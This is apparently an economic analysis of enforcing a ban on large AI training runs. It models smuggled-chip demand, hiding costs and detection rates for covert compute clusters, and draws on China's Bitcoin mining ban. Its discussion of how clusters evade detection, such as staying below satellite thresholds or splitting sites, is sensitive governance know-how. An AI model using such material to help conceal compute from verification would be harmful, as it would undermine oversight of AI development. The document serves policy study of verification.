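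The US rule of November 2026 on renting out chips provides a rough test. Outside China, it drove customers away from the owners of advanced chips. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports a claim by the company GPU Mart that the rule set off a surge of B300 sales, reportedly involving thousands of chips. *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs specialist who saw an unusual number of used B300 systems for sale as operators in Southeast Asia reduced their exposure. Chip rents in the United States fell over the same period. Inside China, the rule made smuggling harder but did not target users, and one reseller said that B300 rents there had risen by nearly 10 percent since mid-November.

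So prices fell where the rule removed customers and rose where it removed supply, as expected from the model. But this evidence covers only a few weeks and comes largely from what traders said. Part of the rise may also have come from higher demand, if Chinese customers who could no longer rent abroad rented at home instead.

### How large k has to be

If a ban comes with supply rules that raise the money price from p0 to p1, one can ask how large k has to be to keep smugglers' revenue from growing. Call the original number of servers Q0 and the elasticity e, without its minus sign. Sales under the ban are Q0 × ((p1 + k)/p0)^(−e), and revenue is p1 times that number. Setting this equal to the original revenue, p0 × Q0, gives

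((p1 + k) / p0)^e = p1 / p0

and solving for k gives

k = p0 × (p1/p0)^(1/e) − p1

With p0 at $3 million, p1 at $6 million and e at 0.5, the exponent is two, so k is 3 × 4 − 6, or $6 million. When e is one, the two terms are equal and k is zero. For example, a buyer with a fixed budget buys half as many servers when the price doubles, so the smuggler's revenue does not change. When e is above one, revenue falls even without k.

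The formula assumes that p stays at its new level when k rises. If smugglers' costs rise with volume, the fall in demand will lower p, and a smaller k will be enough. With the supply response from the last row of the table, if a crackdown doubled the price and a k of $6 million were then added, p would fall to about $4.5 million and revenue to about $242 million, well below the starting point.

Revenue overstates what smugglers earn, because they have to buy the servers. The Next Web (2026) gives a US list price of around $550,000 for a B300 server, so a smuggler who charges $3 million has $2.45 million left to cover his other costs, his risk and any profit. On 100 servers, that comes to $245 million. When the price doubles to $6 million, he has $5.45 million left from each sale, or $273 million on the 50 servers that people still buy when k is $6 million. Revenue has not changed, but the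 margin over hardware costs has grown by 11 percent, because smugglers buy fewer servers.

Keeping that margin constant therefore takes a larger k. If c is the purchase cost of a server, the break-even k is p0 × ((p1 − c)/(p0 − c))^(1/e) − p1. The table compares the two versions when the price doubles from $3 million to $6 million.

| Elasticity | k that keeps revenue level | k that keeps the margin level |
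|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $42 million | $67 million |
| 0.5 | $6 million | $8.8 million |
| 0.75 | $1.6 million | $2.7 million |
| 1 | none | $0.7 million |

On the margin, smugglers start to lose money at an elasticity of about 1.15, even if k is zero. These figures depend on the purchase cost. If that cost is $1.2 million, the highest US price in recent reports, the k needed at an elasticity of 0.5 is about $15 million.

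How much of the margin is profit depends on why the price rose. If smuggling became riskier, competing smugglers would on average need the whole increase to make up for lost shipments and prison terms. But those who are never caught keep the increase, which fits Becker and colleagues' point that heavier penalties raise the realized profits of suppliers who escape punishment. One trader claimed that people in the business were earning around $15 million a month, according to Hindustan Times. If that was the amount left after paying for the hardware, they could earn it by selling six servers a month at late-2026 prices.

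A k that held the total margin at $245 million would keep the trade as a whole from becoming more lucrative. But that margin would be spread over only 45 servers, so each successful delivery would bring in more than twice as much as before.

### When buyers leave and new ones arrive

So far we have considered how a fixed group of buyers responds to a higher price. A use ban would also change the group, which economists call a shift of the demand curve. Becker and colleagues mostly assume that making a good illegal does not in itself change how much people want at a given price, but they say the evidence is unclear.

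The assumption is doubtful for chips. If an agreement reopened legal sales for inference and legal chips were not too scarce, companies that wanted chips for inference would leave the black market even if k were zero. Becker and colleagues make a similar argument about taxing drugs. A government that permits and taxes a good only has to make illegal supply more expensive than legal supply, which is cheaper than suppressing the whole trade.

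Other companies might leave the market because they won't break the law in their own country at any realistic price. A listed company with a bank loan, foreign customers and thousands of employees may decide it can't own an illegal cluster. In the model, this means a k so high that the company never buys.

When demand is inelastic, buyers leaving the market can offset the rise in revenue that k alone cannot. In the worked example, revenue rose from $300 million to $424 million when the price doubled. If 29 percent of demand then disappeared, revenue would return to $300 million even with no hiding cost. At an elasticity of 0.25, 41 percent would have to disappear, whereas the formula gives a k of $42 million per server. Even if the remaining buyers did not react to the price at all, losing half of demand would offset a doubling of the price. Becker and colleagues similarly find that the elasticity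 of demand does not affect how well campaigns to discourage drug use work.

Buyers with good alternatives respond most to price, and they are likely to leave first. Demand among the remaining buyers would then be less elastic than it was for the original group, so any further rise in price would bring smugglers more money than the original figures suggest.

The black market would also gain new buyers, including American and European developers who now train large models on chips they bought legally. Their demand could be large compared with today's black market. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) puts the world's yearly output of AI chips at the equivalent of about 5 million Blackwell chips, which it calls a very rough estimate. At two and a half H100s per Blackwell chip, that is 12.5 million H100e, about 26 times the 480,000 H100e that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China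 in 2025.

If the 100 servers in the example stand for the present black market, legal buyers take around 2,600 on the same scale. Suppose a tenth of these, or 260 servers, would go to training that the ban forbids. The developers who want them now pay about $0.55 million per server. At a full price of $12 million, 22 times as much, they would still want 56 servers if their elasticity of demand were 0.5. Existing black-market buyers would still want 50, bringing the total to 106 servers and $636 million in revenue. The black market would then sell more servers than before the ban and bring in more than twice the revenue.

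That result is too uncertain to rely on. Nobody knows how much of the world's chip output goes to training runs that a ban would forbid, and an elasticity measured for small price changes may not hold for a 22-fold change. The biggest problem is the assumption that every developer would break the law if the price were right. If nineteen in twenty stopped training instead, the newcomers would want only about three servers. Some developers would also already have legal chips and might try to hide those rather than buy from a smuggler.

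Outlawing use could itself raise the smuggler's price, p, only by bringing new buyers to the black market. If these newcomers outnumbered the buyers who left and smugglers' costs rose with volume, p would rise even without new supply rules. A ban only in China would bring few newcomers, since most developers who now buy legally are elsewhere. A worldwide ban could bring many, but it would also leave legal owners with chips they no longer needed, and smugglers might get some of those cheaply.

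### What is known about the elasticity

No one appears to have published an estimate of the price elasticity of demand for AI chips, smuggled or legal. Most of the evidence is about tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

The most careful estimate comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which puts the short-run price elasticity of demand just above one and calls this preliminary. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) quotes the figure as 1.11. The estimate covers open-source models, which several companies may offer at different prices, and measures how customers respond to the price of each offer. A customer who switches to a cheaper provider of the same model counts as lost demand for the old one, even though he uses as much AI as before. If all providers raised their prices together, customers couldn't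 avoid the increase by switching, so the elasticity for the whole market is probably lower.

*State of AI* (2026) analyzes 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, and describes demand as inelastic overall. Businesses with critical tasks pay high prices, while hobbyists switch to whatever is cheap. It also finds some evidence that people use very cheap models for many more tasks and end up consuming more in total. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes elasticities between 0.2 and 0.7 for AI computing in its energy model, based on earlier research into internet services.

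Flight (2026), an analyst at the investment firm Citadel Securities, reads the market differently. His note for clients, *Elastic Expectations*, reports that token prices fell by 40 percent from the end of June to August 2026. In July alone, AI spending per employee rose by 9 percent at the median firm in a sample of more than 70,000, and by 49 percent among the top 1 percent of firms by spending. If the lower price had caused all of that growth, demand would be elastic, because spending rises after a price cut only if the quantity bought grows enough to more than offset the cut. But the models were also improving and companies were finding new uses for them, so some of the growth would have happened at the old price. Flight also complains of a lack of good data on prices and quantities.

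None of these figures carries over directly to chips. If hardware makes up half the cost of an AI service, a 10 percent rise in chip prices raises the cost of the service by 5 percent, and customers respond only to that 5 percent. That makes demand for chips less elastic than demand for tokens. But companies can also replace one chip with another. Chinese firms have been adapting gaming processors for AI work, according to Tom's Hardware, and OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market* mentions a workstation chip that is popular with start-ups. Demand for B300 servers is therefore probably more elastic than demand for computing power as a whole.

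Recent rentals suggest that demand may be inelastic in the short run. The price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and customers who had secured chips without a long contract would not give them up. But this happened during a boom, when the value of computing power was rising along with its price.

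The evidence from the Chinese black market covers prices but not quantities. Freedom Bunker calculates that the $3 million a buyer pays for a B300 server would rent an identical one continuously for about six years at American rates, probably longer than the chips will stay useful. Some buyers therefore want the hardware very badly, though there may be few of them. The Insider's *WP*, a Russian summary of the Washington Post's report from Shenzhen, cites a trader, Wu, who recalled that a B300 server had cost $2 million two months earlier. He said that tighter supply would push prices up, but that past a certain point demand would become very low, which would be bad for business. If he is right, demand becomes more elastic as the price rises, and sellers may not gain much if the price doubled. However, he is only one trader, and he was talking about customers who could use the servers openly.

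The break-even k depends heavily on the elasticity, which is uncertain. If the money price doubles from $3 million to $6 million, keeping smugglers' revenue unchanged requires a k of $90 million per server at an elasticity of 0.2, about $2 million at 0.7, and nothing at 1.11. The elasticity of 0.5 is borrowed from drug research and is little more than a convenient example.

A single elasticity may also poorly describe the demand of someone who wants chips for one secret training run. If his project needs 50 servers and he can spend a total of $500 million, he can bear a full price of up to $10 million per server. With p at $6 million, he buys all 50 when k is $4 million and perhaps none when k is $5 million. He could instead buy 25 servers and train for twice as long, but that would give the police twice as long to find them.

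## What it costs to keep a cluster hidden

In the worked example, the buyer's hiding costs and expected punishment, k, had to total $6 million per server to offset a doubling of the smuggler's price. Whether a ban could impose that cost depends mostly on the cluster's size. A hundred thousand chips need about as much electricity as a power station produces, while a hundred chips use about as much as an ordinary mid-size business. Nobody seems to have published a figure for k, so the only way to estimate it is to add up its parts, several of which are guesses.

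### What the owner gives up

For a company, the largest cost of hiding a cluster is probably the lost rent from customers. A B300 server in China brought in about $325,000 a year at the top rent reported in April 2026. If the owner of 125 such servers (1,000 chips) could take no outside customers, it would lose up to $41 million a year, or $1.3 million per server over four years.

If he used the chips in his own business, for instance to write software, he would recover little of this, because a legal model could do much of the same work. Unlike Shanghai Shuoyao, he also could not borrow against the machines, so he would have to pay the full price himself.

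These losses matter much less to a buyer who never planned to sell anything. A military program, for example, might want a more capable model than its rivals have, and it would lose no revenue by keeping that model secret. So k is lower for such a buyer than for a cloud company, even if their clusters are identical and the police are equally good at finding both.

Both kinds of buyer have to deal with repairs, but repairs make a large cluster harder to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) treats the hands-on maintenance that large training runs need as the main obstacle to running one at a site that is hard to reach. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips has about 55 failures a day, while a cluster of 100 has one every two or three weeks. The owner of the small cluster can switch off a broken server and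 keep using the rest, but the owner of the large one needs technicians on site and a steady supply of spare parts. Under a use ban, any of those technicians or suppliers could report the owner.

He also needs engineers who can run a large training job. They can earn a lot legally, so a secret employer would have to pay them extra for the risk of prison and for years of work they could never mention to another employer. He must also keep them quiet. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how governments have handled this. At Los Alamos, where the United States developed the first atomic bombs, staff lived on site and could not communicate with the outside world. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the National Security Agency began treating every employee as a possible risk, monitoring staff for unusual behavior, requiring two people to approve sensitive decisions and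 bringing in independent auditors. A private owner would struggle to copy any of this, since he could hardly go to the police if an employee talked.

A hidden cluster is also likely to be in a worse location. Companies that build legal data centers look for sites where they can get a large power connection quickly, and they apply for it openly. An owner who has to avoid attention may wait longer or settle for a site with less power. The delay would cost him far more than a high electricity price. If a $3 million server is useful for four years, each idle year wastes $750,000. An eight-chip H100 server draws about ten kilowatts, which costs roughly $9,000 a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A B300 server draws more, but even a doubled electricity bill would hardly matter to someone who had paid a smuggler's price for the server.

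### How detection shortens a cluster's life

The most expensive part of k may be the risk of losing the machines. Suppose that the police find hidden clusters at a constant yearly rate h, and that they confiscate everything when they do. The chance that a cluster is still running after t years is e^(−ht). If the chips are useful for T years, the expected number of years the owner gets out of them is the sum of these chances over that period:

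(1 − e^(−hT)) / h

With h at 0.5 and T at four years, this is about 1.7 years. (A rate of 0.5 means a 39 percent chance of discovery in the first year, not 50 percent, because the risk applies only for as long as the cluster is still undiscovered.)

The table shows other rates, and its last column converts the lost time into a cost per server. An owner who pays $3 million for 1.7 expected years of use pays as much per year as one who pays $6.9 million for a server he can keep for all four years. The risk of seizure therefore adds $3.9 million to his full price, not counting any fine or prison sentence.

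| Yearly rate h | Chance of discovery in year one | Chance of lasting four years | Expected useful years | Added cost of a $3 million server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 4.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 10% | 67% | 3.3 | $0.6 million |
| 0.25 | 22% | 37% | 2.5 | $1.7 million |
| 0.5 | 39% | 14% | 1.7 | $3.9 million |
| 1 | 63% | 2% | 1.0 | $9.2 million |
| 2 | 86% | under 0.1% | 0.5 | $21 million |

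The added cost is proportional to the server's price, so it grows when smugglers charge more. A discovery rate of 0.4 per year means roughly a one-in-three chance of discovery in the first year. At that rate, the server's expected life falls to two years and the cost per useful year doubles. This adds $6 million to the cost of a $6 million server, which is the k needed in the worked example. If demand is as inelastic as drug demand, this risk could keep smugglers' revenue from growing even if the owner faced no other hiding cost.

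This somewhat overstates the loss, because chips are worth most when they are new. If a server's value declines at a rate of 30 percent a year as better chips appear, a detection rate of 0.5 removes just under half of the value the owner would have got from it, compared with 57 percent if its value stayed constant.

A bigger complication is that the calculation assumes each owner buys only once. An owner who is still rich and free after the police take his servers may go back to the smuggler. Suppose that all buyers replace whatever they lose, and that the elasticity of demand is 0.5. At a detection rate of 0.5, they want 34 percent fewer years of server use, but they need 2.3 times as many servers to get each year of it. Smugglers who used to sell 100 servers would sell about 152. A ban that relied on confiscation alone could therefore enlarge the black market. Prison matters partly because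 it keeps a convicted owner from buying again.

The calculation also assumes that the owner wants to run the machines for as long as possible. Someone who wants a single trained model needs them only until the run is over, and can then copy the model and take it elsewhere. A thousand H100s would reach MIRI's training limit in 11.7 days. Even at a detection rate of 2 per year, the police would find them in time in about 6 percent of cases. If the owner first spent six months collecting and installing the machines at the same risk, the police would find them in about 65 percent of cases. For short runs, most of the deterrence has to come from the risk of being caught while buying and installing the machines.

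### What investigators can see

Electricity use is the easiest sign to look for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so a large cluster also needs cooling equipment, much of it outdoors where satellites can photograph it.

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how these signs weaken as clusters get smaller. They assumed about one kilowatt per H100, so their power figures are slightly lower.

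| Cluster size (H100e) | Power | Cooling equipment | What else looks like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Very large water-cooled plants | The largest data centers and cryptocurrency mines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 data centers worldwide, smelters, paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses |
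| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | Millions of businesses in the US alone |

A building for 10,000 H100s may cover only 2,000 square meters. Cooling towers are common on very large American commercial buildings, but only 3 percent of those under about 18,500 square meters have one, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A cluster a tenth the size needs no cooling towers, and its chillers look like a supermarket's.

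Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100e, and may fail below that. They rely on a program by Joshua Clymer that picks out data centers in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. This is a single study with very few small sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better. The threshold also applies to sites whose owners aren't trying to hide them. If owners do try, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, although they consider the larger size difficult to conceal. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so a 10 MW site can hold more H100e than it used to.

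A foreign government can use satellites without asking permission. Aircraft take sharper pictures but need access to the country's airspace. Electricity records could reveal a building that draws constant power, but only if the utility cooperates. Cryptocurrency mines also use power in much the same way, so the records alone may not identify a cluster.

### Records and informants

To find clusters too small to see from above, investigators would have to start by tracing chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78 percent) to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

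Chips can be hard to locate even when their owners are known. Using public sources, Epoch AI has located the buildings that house just 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) listed more than 500 large AI systems from public data and estimated that they made up just 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Most owners of the systems missing from the list had presumably made no great effort to hide them.

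Registration would make the ownership records more useful. If all owners had to declare their chips, inspectors could compare the declarations with the manufacturers' sales and ask anyone with a shortfall where the missing chips went. Inspectors would first reach the last legal owner, who would have a strong reason to name the buyer. Chinese buyers today face little risk of being exposed this way.

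The owner of a hidden cluster also has to buy many specialized parts besides chips, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests searching the documents of companies that supply data centers. It also lists news reports and social media posts as possible leads. Payments leave records too. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) combined trade data with corporate records to map the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. Yet of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include financial intelligence, while six include satellites.

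Informants may be the most serious threat to an owner, because they can report a cluster of any size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human intelligence, which includes spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible within a year. If each person who knows about a cluster has a 1 percent chance per year of giving it away, independently of the others, the detection rate is about 0.1 per year with ten people, 0.5 with fifty and 1 with a hundred. At that last rate, a cluster would stay hidden for about a year on average, even if satellites never detected it.

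The 1 percent figure is an illustration. Rewards for whistleblowers, which MIRI's draft includes, would raise it, while loyalty to the employer or fear of it would lower the figure. In some countries, an informant might also doubt that the police would act. But larger clusters involve more people. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

### How much a state could hide

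The most detailed estimate concerns a government, not a private buyer, and accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which a group of forecasters set out Plan A, the US–China deal mentioned earlier. *Introducing Plan A*, Astral Codex Ten's summary, reports that the forecasters expect 98.5 percent of existing chips to be located. Most are in data centers that are too large and use too much power to hide, and the rest of the 98.5 percent would be traced through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC. The remaining 1.5 percent of chips might stay hidden.

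The group's supplement on covert projects assumes that the Chinese government starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. It estimates that China could then obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (80 percent interval) without leaving unambiguous evidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100e, not counting the chance that somebody discovers the project later. That is more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

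In the scenario's branch where China cheats, the forecasters assume a smaller project of about 500,000 H100e. At 1.3 kilowatts each, that many H100s would draw 650 MW, or 65 times the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable, though the more efficient chips of 2029 would need less. The project would need either one very large site or dozens of smaller ones, each with its own staff.

According to the summary, a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Some readers doubted this, because in the scenario an open race reaches superintelligence in about a year from the same starting point. The forecasters reply that the hidden project would have very few chips. The world would have about 200 million H100e at that point, half of them in use for AI research, so the project's 500,000 would be half a percent of the research total. This is less reassuring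 under an outright training ban, because the hidden project would only have to pass the point where everyone else stopped. Under Plan A, it has to overtake legal developers who are still advancing.

Another objection is that chips wear out. One critic of the plan thinks most fail after about five years of use. If so, a ten-year project would have to return to the black market halfway through unless it had stored enough spares. Smuggled chips might be much harder to get by then, and each purchase would give the police another chance to find the project.

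The decade is how long the project would need to succeed, not an estimate of how long it would stay hidden. The forecasters say only that discovery seems very likely for a project of 500,000 H100e, and they are less sure of this than that verification technology will improve by 2040. If "very likely" means a 90 percent chance over ten years, the yearly detection rate is about 0.23. Over four years, the owner could still expect 2.6 years of use from his chips. So even if discovery is very likely within a decade, the risk can be a fairly weak deterrent over the life of a chip.

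The forecasters describe these estimates as uncertain and say that team members had different intuitions about them. The estimates also apply to a state with its own police and spies. A government that shelters a cluster on its territory can remove many of the problems a private owner would face, including the risk of arrest.

### Large clusters and small ones

Two example clusters of smuggled B300 servers show how the parts of k combine for private owners. Each server is equivalent to about 20 H100e and costs $3 million. The large cluster has 500 servers, or 10,000 H100e, and a hundred people know about it. The small one has five servers, or 100 H100e, and three people know about it. Suppose the risk of discovery comes only from these people, at 1 percent per person per year, and each of them costs the owner an extra $200,000 a year.

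| | Large cluster | Small cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly detection rate | 1 | 0.03 |
| Expected useful years, out of four | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Added cost of seizure, per server | $9.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Extra pay, per server | under $0.1 million | $0.5 million |
| Total k, per server | $9.3 million | $0.6 million |

Extra pay for staff costs a small owner more per server because he has fewer servers to spread it over, though a researcher who runs the machines himself avoids it. The expected loss from seizure is much larger, and it rises per server as the cluster grows, because each additional person who knows about the cluster raises the risk to every server.

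The table leaves out fines, prison and lost customers, and it probably understates the difference between the large cluster and the small one. Satellites and power records would raise the detection rate for the large cluster but barely change it for the small one. The large cluster's owner also has more revenue to lose, while a small laboratory may have wanted the chips only for its own research. A cluster below MIRI's limit of 16 H100e would not have to hide.

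With these numbers, the full price of a server rises from $3 million to $12.3 million in the large cluster and to $3.6 million in the small one. At an elasticity of 0.5, purchases for large clusters would fall by about half and purchases for small ones by less than a tenth. Buyers could also build smaller clusters, which would weaken the effect on total sales. How much that matters depends on how many chips a prohibited run needs, and better algorithms and faster chips would keep lowering that number.

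## What earlier bans on use did to demand

Those detection rates and the response of buyers were both assumptions. Past bans offer some evidence of how buyers respond. The closest case is China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining, which made it illegal to run large numbers of computers that used a lot of power and that people already owned.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialized machines that make trillions of guesses per second at a numerical puzzle. Whoever solves it first adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and receives new coins. Most miners join pools, which combine their machines and share the proceeds. Analysts measure mining by its hashrate, the number of guesses per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is 10^18 guesses per second.

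China's crackdown on cryptocurrency mining began in May 2021, and provincial governments carried it out over the following weeks. Inner Mongolia and Qinghai ordered all mines to close and encouraged citizens to report illegal ones, according to Hong Kong Free Press's *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021). China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that officials in Sichuan, where miners used cheap hydropower, listed 26 suspected projects. The province's mines lost power at midnight on a Sunday in June.

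China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021) reports that eleven Chinese national agencies issued a joint notice in September defining mining as using special machines to compute and produce virtual currency. The ban therefore applied to running the machines. The government cited energy and carbon emissions as its reasons. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) adds that Beijing would judge local governments' energy-saving record partly by whether they kept new mines out.

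### How far mining fell

China's share of world bitcoin mining was shrinking before the ban. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, put it at 75.5 percent in September 2019 and 46 percent in April 2021, using data from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group. After the ban, the Centre's figure dropped to zero for July and August. Its *Bitcoin mining* (2022) then reported a sudden return to 22 percent in September.

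The Centre's series ends in January 2022. The later figures in the table come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) explains that the service combines pool data with data on machine sales and the software miners install. The two series are therefore not strictly comparable.

| Date | China's share of world mining | Hashrate in China (EH/s) |
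|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | – |
| April 2021 | 46% | about 70 |
| July–August 2021 | 0% reported | 0 reported |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | 145 |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 115 |

The April 2021 hashrate for China is a rough calculation. The Centre's January figures imply a world total of about 149 EH/s, and China's 46 percent share of that is close to 70 EH/s. On these numbers, mining in China was down from its April level by more than half in September 2021 and by about 40 percent in January 2022.

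The zero in between is almost certainly wrong. The Centre estimates where mining happens from a few cooperating pools, which tell it which countries their members' internet addresses are in. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* states that these pools covered only 32 to 38 percent of world mining. Miners can disguise their location, and after the ban those in China had a strong reason to. Germany and Ireland have sizeable shares in the data even though the Centre knows of no significant mining in either. In late 2021, when the official figure for China was still zero, several sources told CNBC that as much as 20 percent of the world's miners were there.

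The Centre doubts that anyone could have found or built so many hidden sites within a month. It thinks many miners never stopped and at first made their machines appear to be abroad. Its figures support this. Between August and September, reported mining in China rose by 30 EH/s, but the world total implied by its figures rose by only 16 EH/s. Reported mining outside China must therefore have fallen by about 14 EH/s, while the industry there was growing. So nearly half of the reported rise in China was probably a change in where miners appeared to be.

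Still, many machines did shut down. Analysts estimate global hashrate from how quickly the network solves its puzzles, so miners cannot hide it by disguising their location. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, reported that hashrate fell by 38 percent in June 2021, roughly China's share of world mining just before the crackdown. It recovered about a fifth in July and August, and by late December it was almost back to its pre-ban level.

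Part of that recovery came from Chinese miners who had moved. The largest companies had foreign contacts and money, and many shipped their machines to Kazakhstan or the United States. One American company, Foundry, helped bring in more than $400 million of equipment from China. The world's demand for mining fell for about six months, and China's for longer. A training ban in one country might have a similar result. If all the major countries joined, developers would have nowhere legal to go, and we cannot infer from the mining ban how many would quit and how many would hide.

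### The revival

In November 2025 Reuters reported that mining was returning to China. The report, summarized in Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025), cites the 14 percent share in the table and describes miners using cheap electricity and surplus data-center space in provinces such as Xinjiang. TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) argues, however, that mining never entirely left the country, and that much of what remained is in Xinjiang, a region so large and thinly populated that outsiders struggle to verify what is there.

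By late 2025, China's hashrate was about twice what it had been before the ban, though its share of the world total had fallen by more than two-thirds. Mining machines had become faster and more efficient, so the higher hashrate does not mean that people were running more machines or using more power. If China had kept its 46 percent share, its hashrate would have been about 470 EH/s. The ban may therefore have cut mining in China by as much as 70 percent from what it would otherwise have been, though China's share had already begun to fall before 2021.

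Whether that counts as success depends on the ban's purpose. A government that wants to save electricity can be fairly satisfied with it. But MIRI's limits on training are measured in operations, and AI chips get faster every year. If hidden training followed the same path as hidden mining, it would be much smaller than without a ban, yet after four years it would still be large enough to exceed a fixed limit many times over.

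Enforcement of China's ban on bitcoin mining seems to have varied with the government's need for electricity. In 2021 China had its worst energy shortage in a decade. By 2025 the provinces where miners gathered had surplus electricity, so local officials had less reason to close mines. Mining in remote parts of Xinjiang was apparently tolerated as long as operators kept quiet, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025). Some bragged about their operations on social media, which may have set off a round of inspections in December 2025.

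Those inspections show how hard it is to measure a hidden industry. Jack Jianping Kong, who runs a Chinese chip company, wrote that the world's hashrate had fallen by 100 EH/s in a day and that at least 400,000 machines in China had shut down. If all of that had been in Xinjiang, China would have lost more than two thirds of its mining. TheEnergyMag compared the figures that individual pools reported and found the steepest declines at two North American pools, whose members had switched off during a cold snap to relieve the power grid. A few days later, SpiderPool was the only major pool with a lasting decline, of about 20 EH/s, or around 14 percent of Chinese mining. Other miners in Xinjiang may have switched off until the inspectors left.

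Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, attributes a further decline in Chinese mining in 2026 to continuing enforcement in Xinjiang. But the price of Bitcoin had also halved, and miners worldwide were switching off older machines. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, the world's hashrate fell by about 9 percent and China's by 21 percent. If Chinese miners were no more sensitive to the price than others, enforcement accounts for a little over half of China's decline.

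Venezuela also bans mining and reaffirmed the ban in May 2026, yet its hashrate rose by about a fifth in the following quarter. Philpot explains that the state runs most of the mines and enforces the ban against private miners who draw power from the residential grid.

### How officials found the mines

To find banned crypto miners, Chinese authorities looked for unusual electricity use and internet traffic typical of mining, raided suspected sites, and asked local officials to inspect their own institutions. Many of those they caught had been using someone else's power. Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) describes a campaign in Zhejiang and Jiangsu, where investigators found hundreds of miners in public institutions. In Jiangsu, 21 percent of the internet addresses linked to mining belonged to state-owned institutions. Zhejiang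 penalized nearly 50 people, 21 of whom worked for state companies or Communist Party agencies.

These were easy targets because the government already controlled the buildings. *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (Ouyang, 2021) reported that the country's main economic planning agency would concentrate on industrial-scale mining and state-owned entities.

Miners who stayed in China split up their operations. One source told CNBC that they typically worked in units of 20 megawatts or less, and a miner in Sichuan told CNBC that anything above one megawatt at a single site now counted as sizable. One expert thought medium-sized miners did worst, because they could not sell their machines to recover their losses and could not run at full capacity again without their power use being too easy to spot. That fits the previous section's estimates for AI clusters, in which a large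 site was much more expensive to hide than a small one.

Ben's own case fits less well. He ran two sites in Sichuan, of 12 and 8 megawatts. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the larger one could have powered about 9,000 H100s, enough to reach MIRI's training limit in a day and a half. A data center that size is also large enough for satellites to find reliably. The authorities did notice something and passed the matter to local officials, who telephoned the power plant that supplied him. The plant's owner liked Ben and covered for him. Ben switched off for a few days and then resumed.

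Detecting a crypto mine's power use was not enough, because someone local still had to investigate and had reasons not to. A mine is a good customer for a small power plant, and officials can benefit from it too. Bloomberg's *China Warns State Firms on Crypto Mining, Mulls Punitive Steps* (2021) reports that the Communist Party expelled Xiao Yi, a former official in Jiangxi province, for taking bribes and for helping mining companies against government policy, among other violations. Under a training ban, international inspectors could reduce this problem if the host state let them visit suspicious sites themselves.

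Some cryptocurrency mines had posed as data centers, according to Huanqiu's *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿*, a Chinese article on the ban. Shanghai responded by making data-center operators do some of the policing. A 2022 order from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知*, required them to check their own facilities and their customers for mining, stop any they found, and sign a pledge not to take part. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark against their credit record. A country that wanted to register AI clusters could use the same approach, but it would need heavier penalties, because someone who has paid $3 million for a server will not give it up over a doubled electricity bill.

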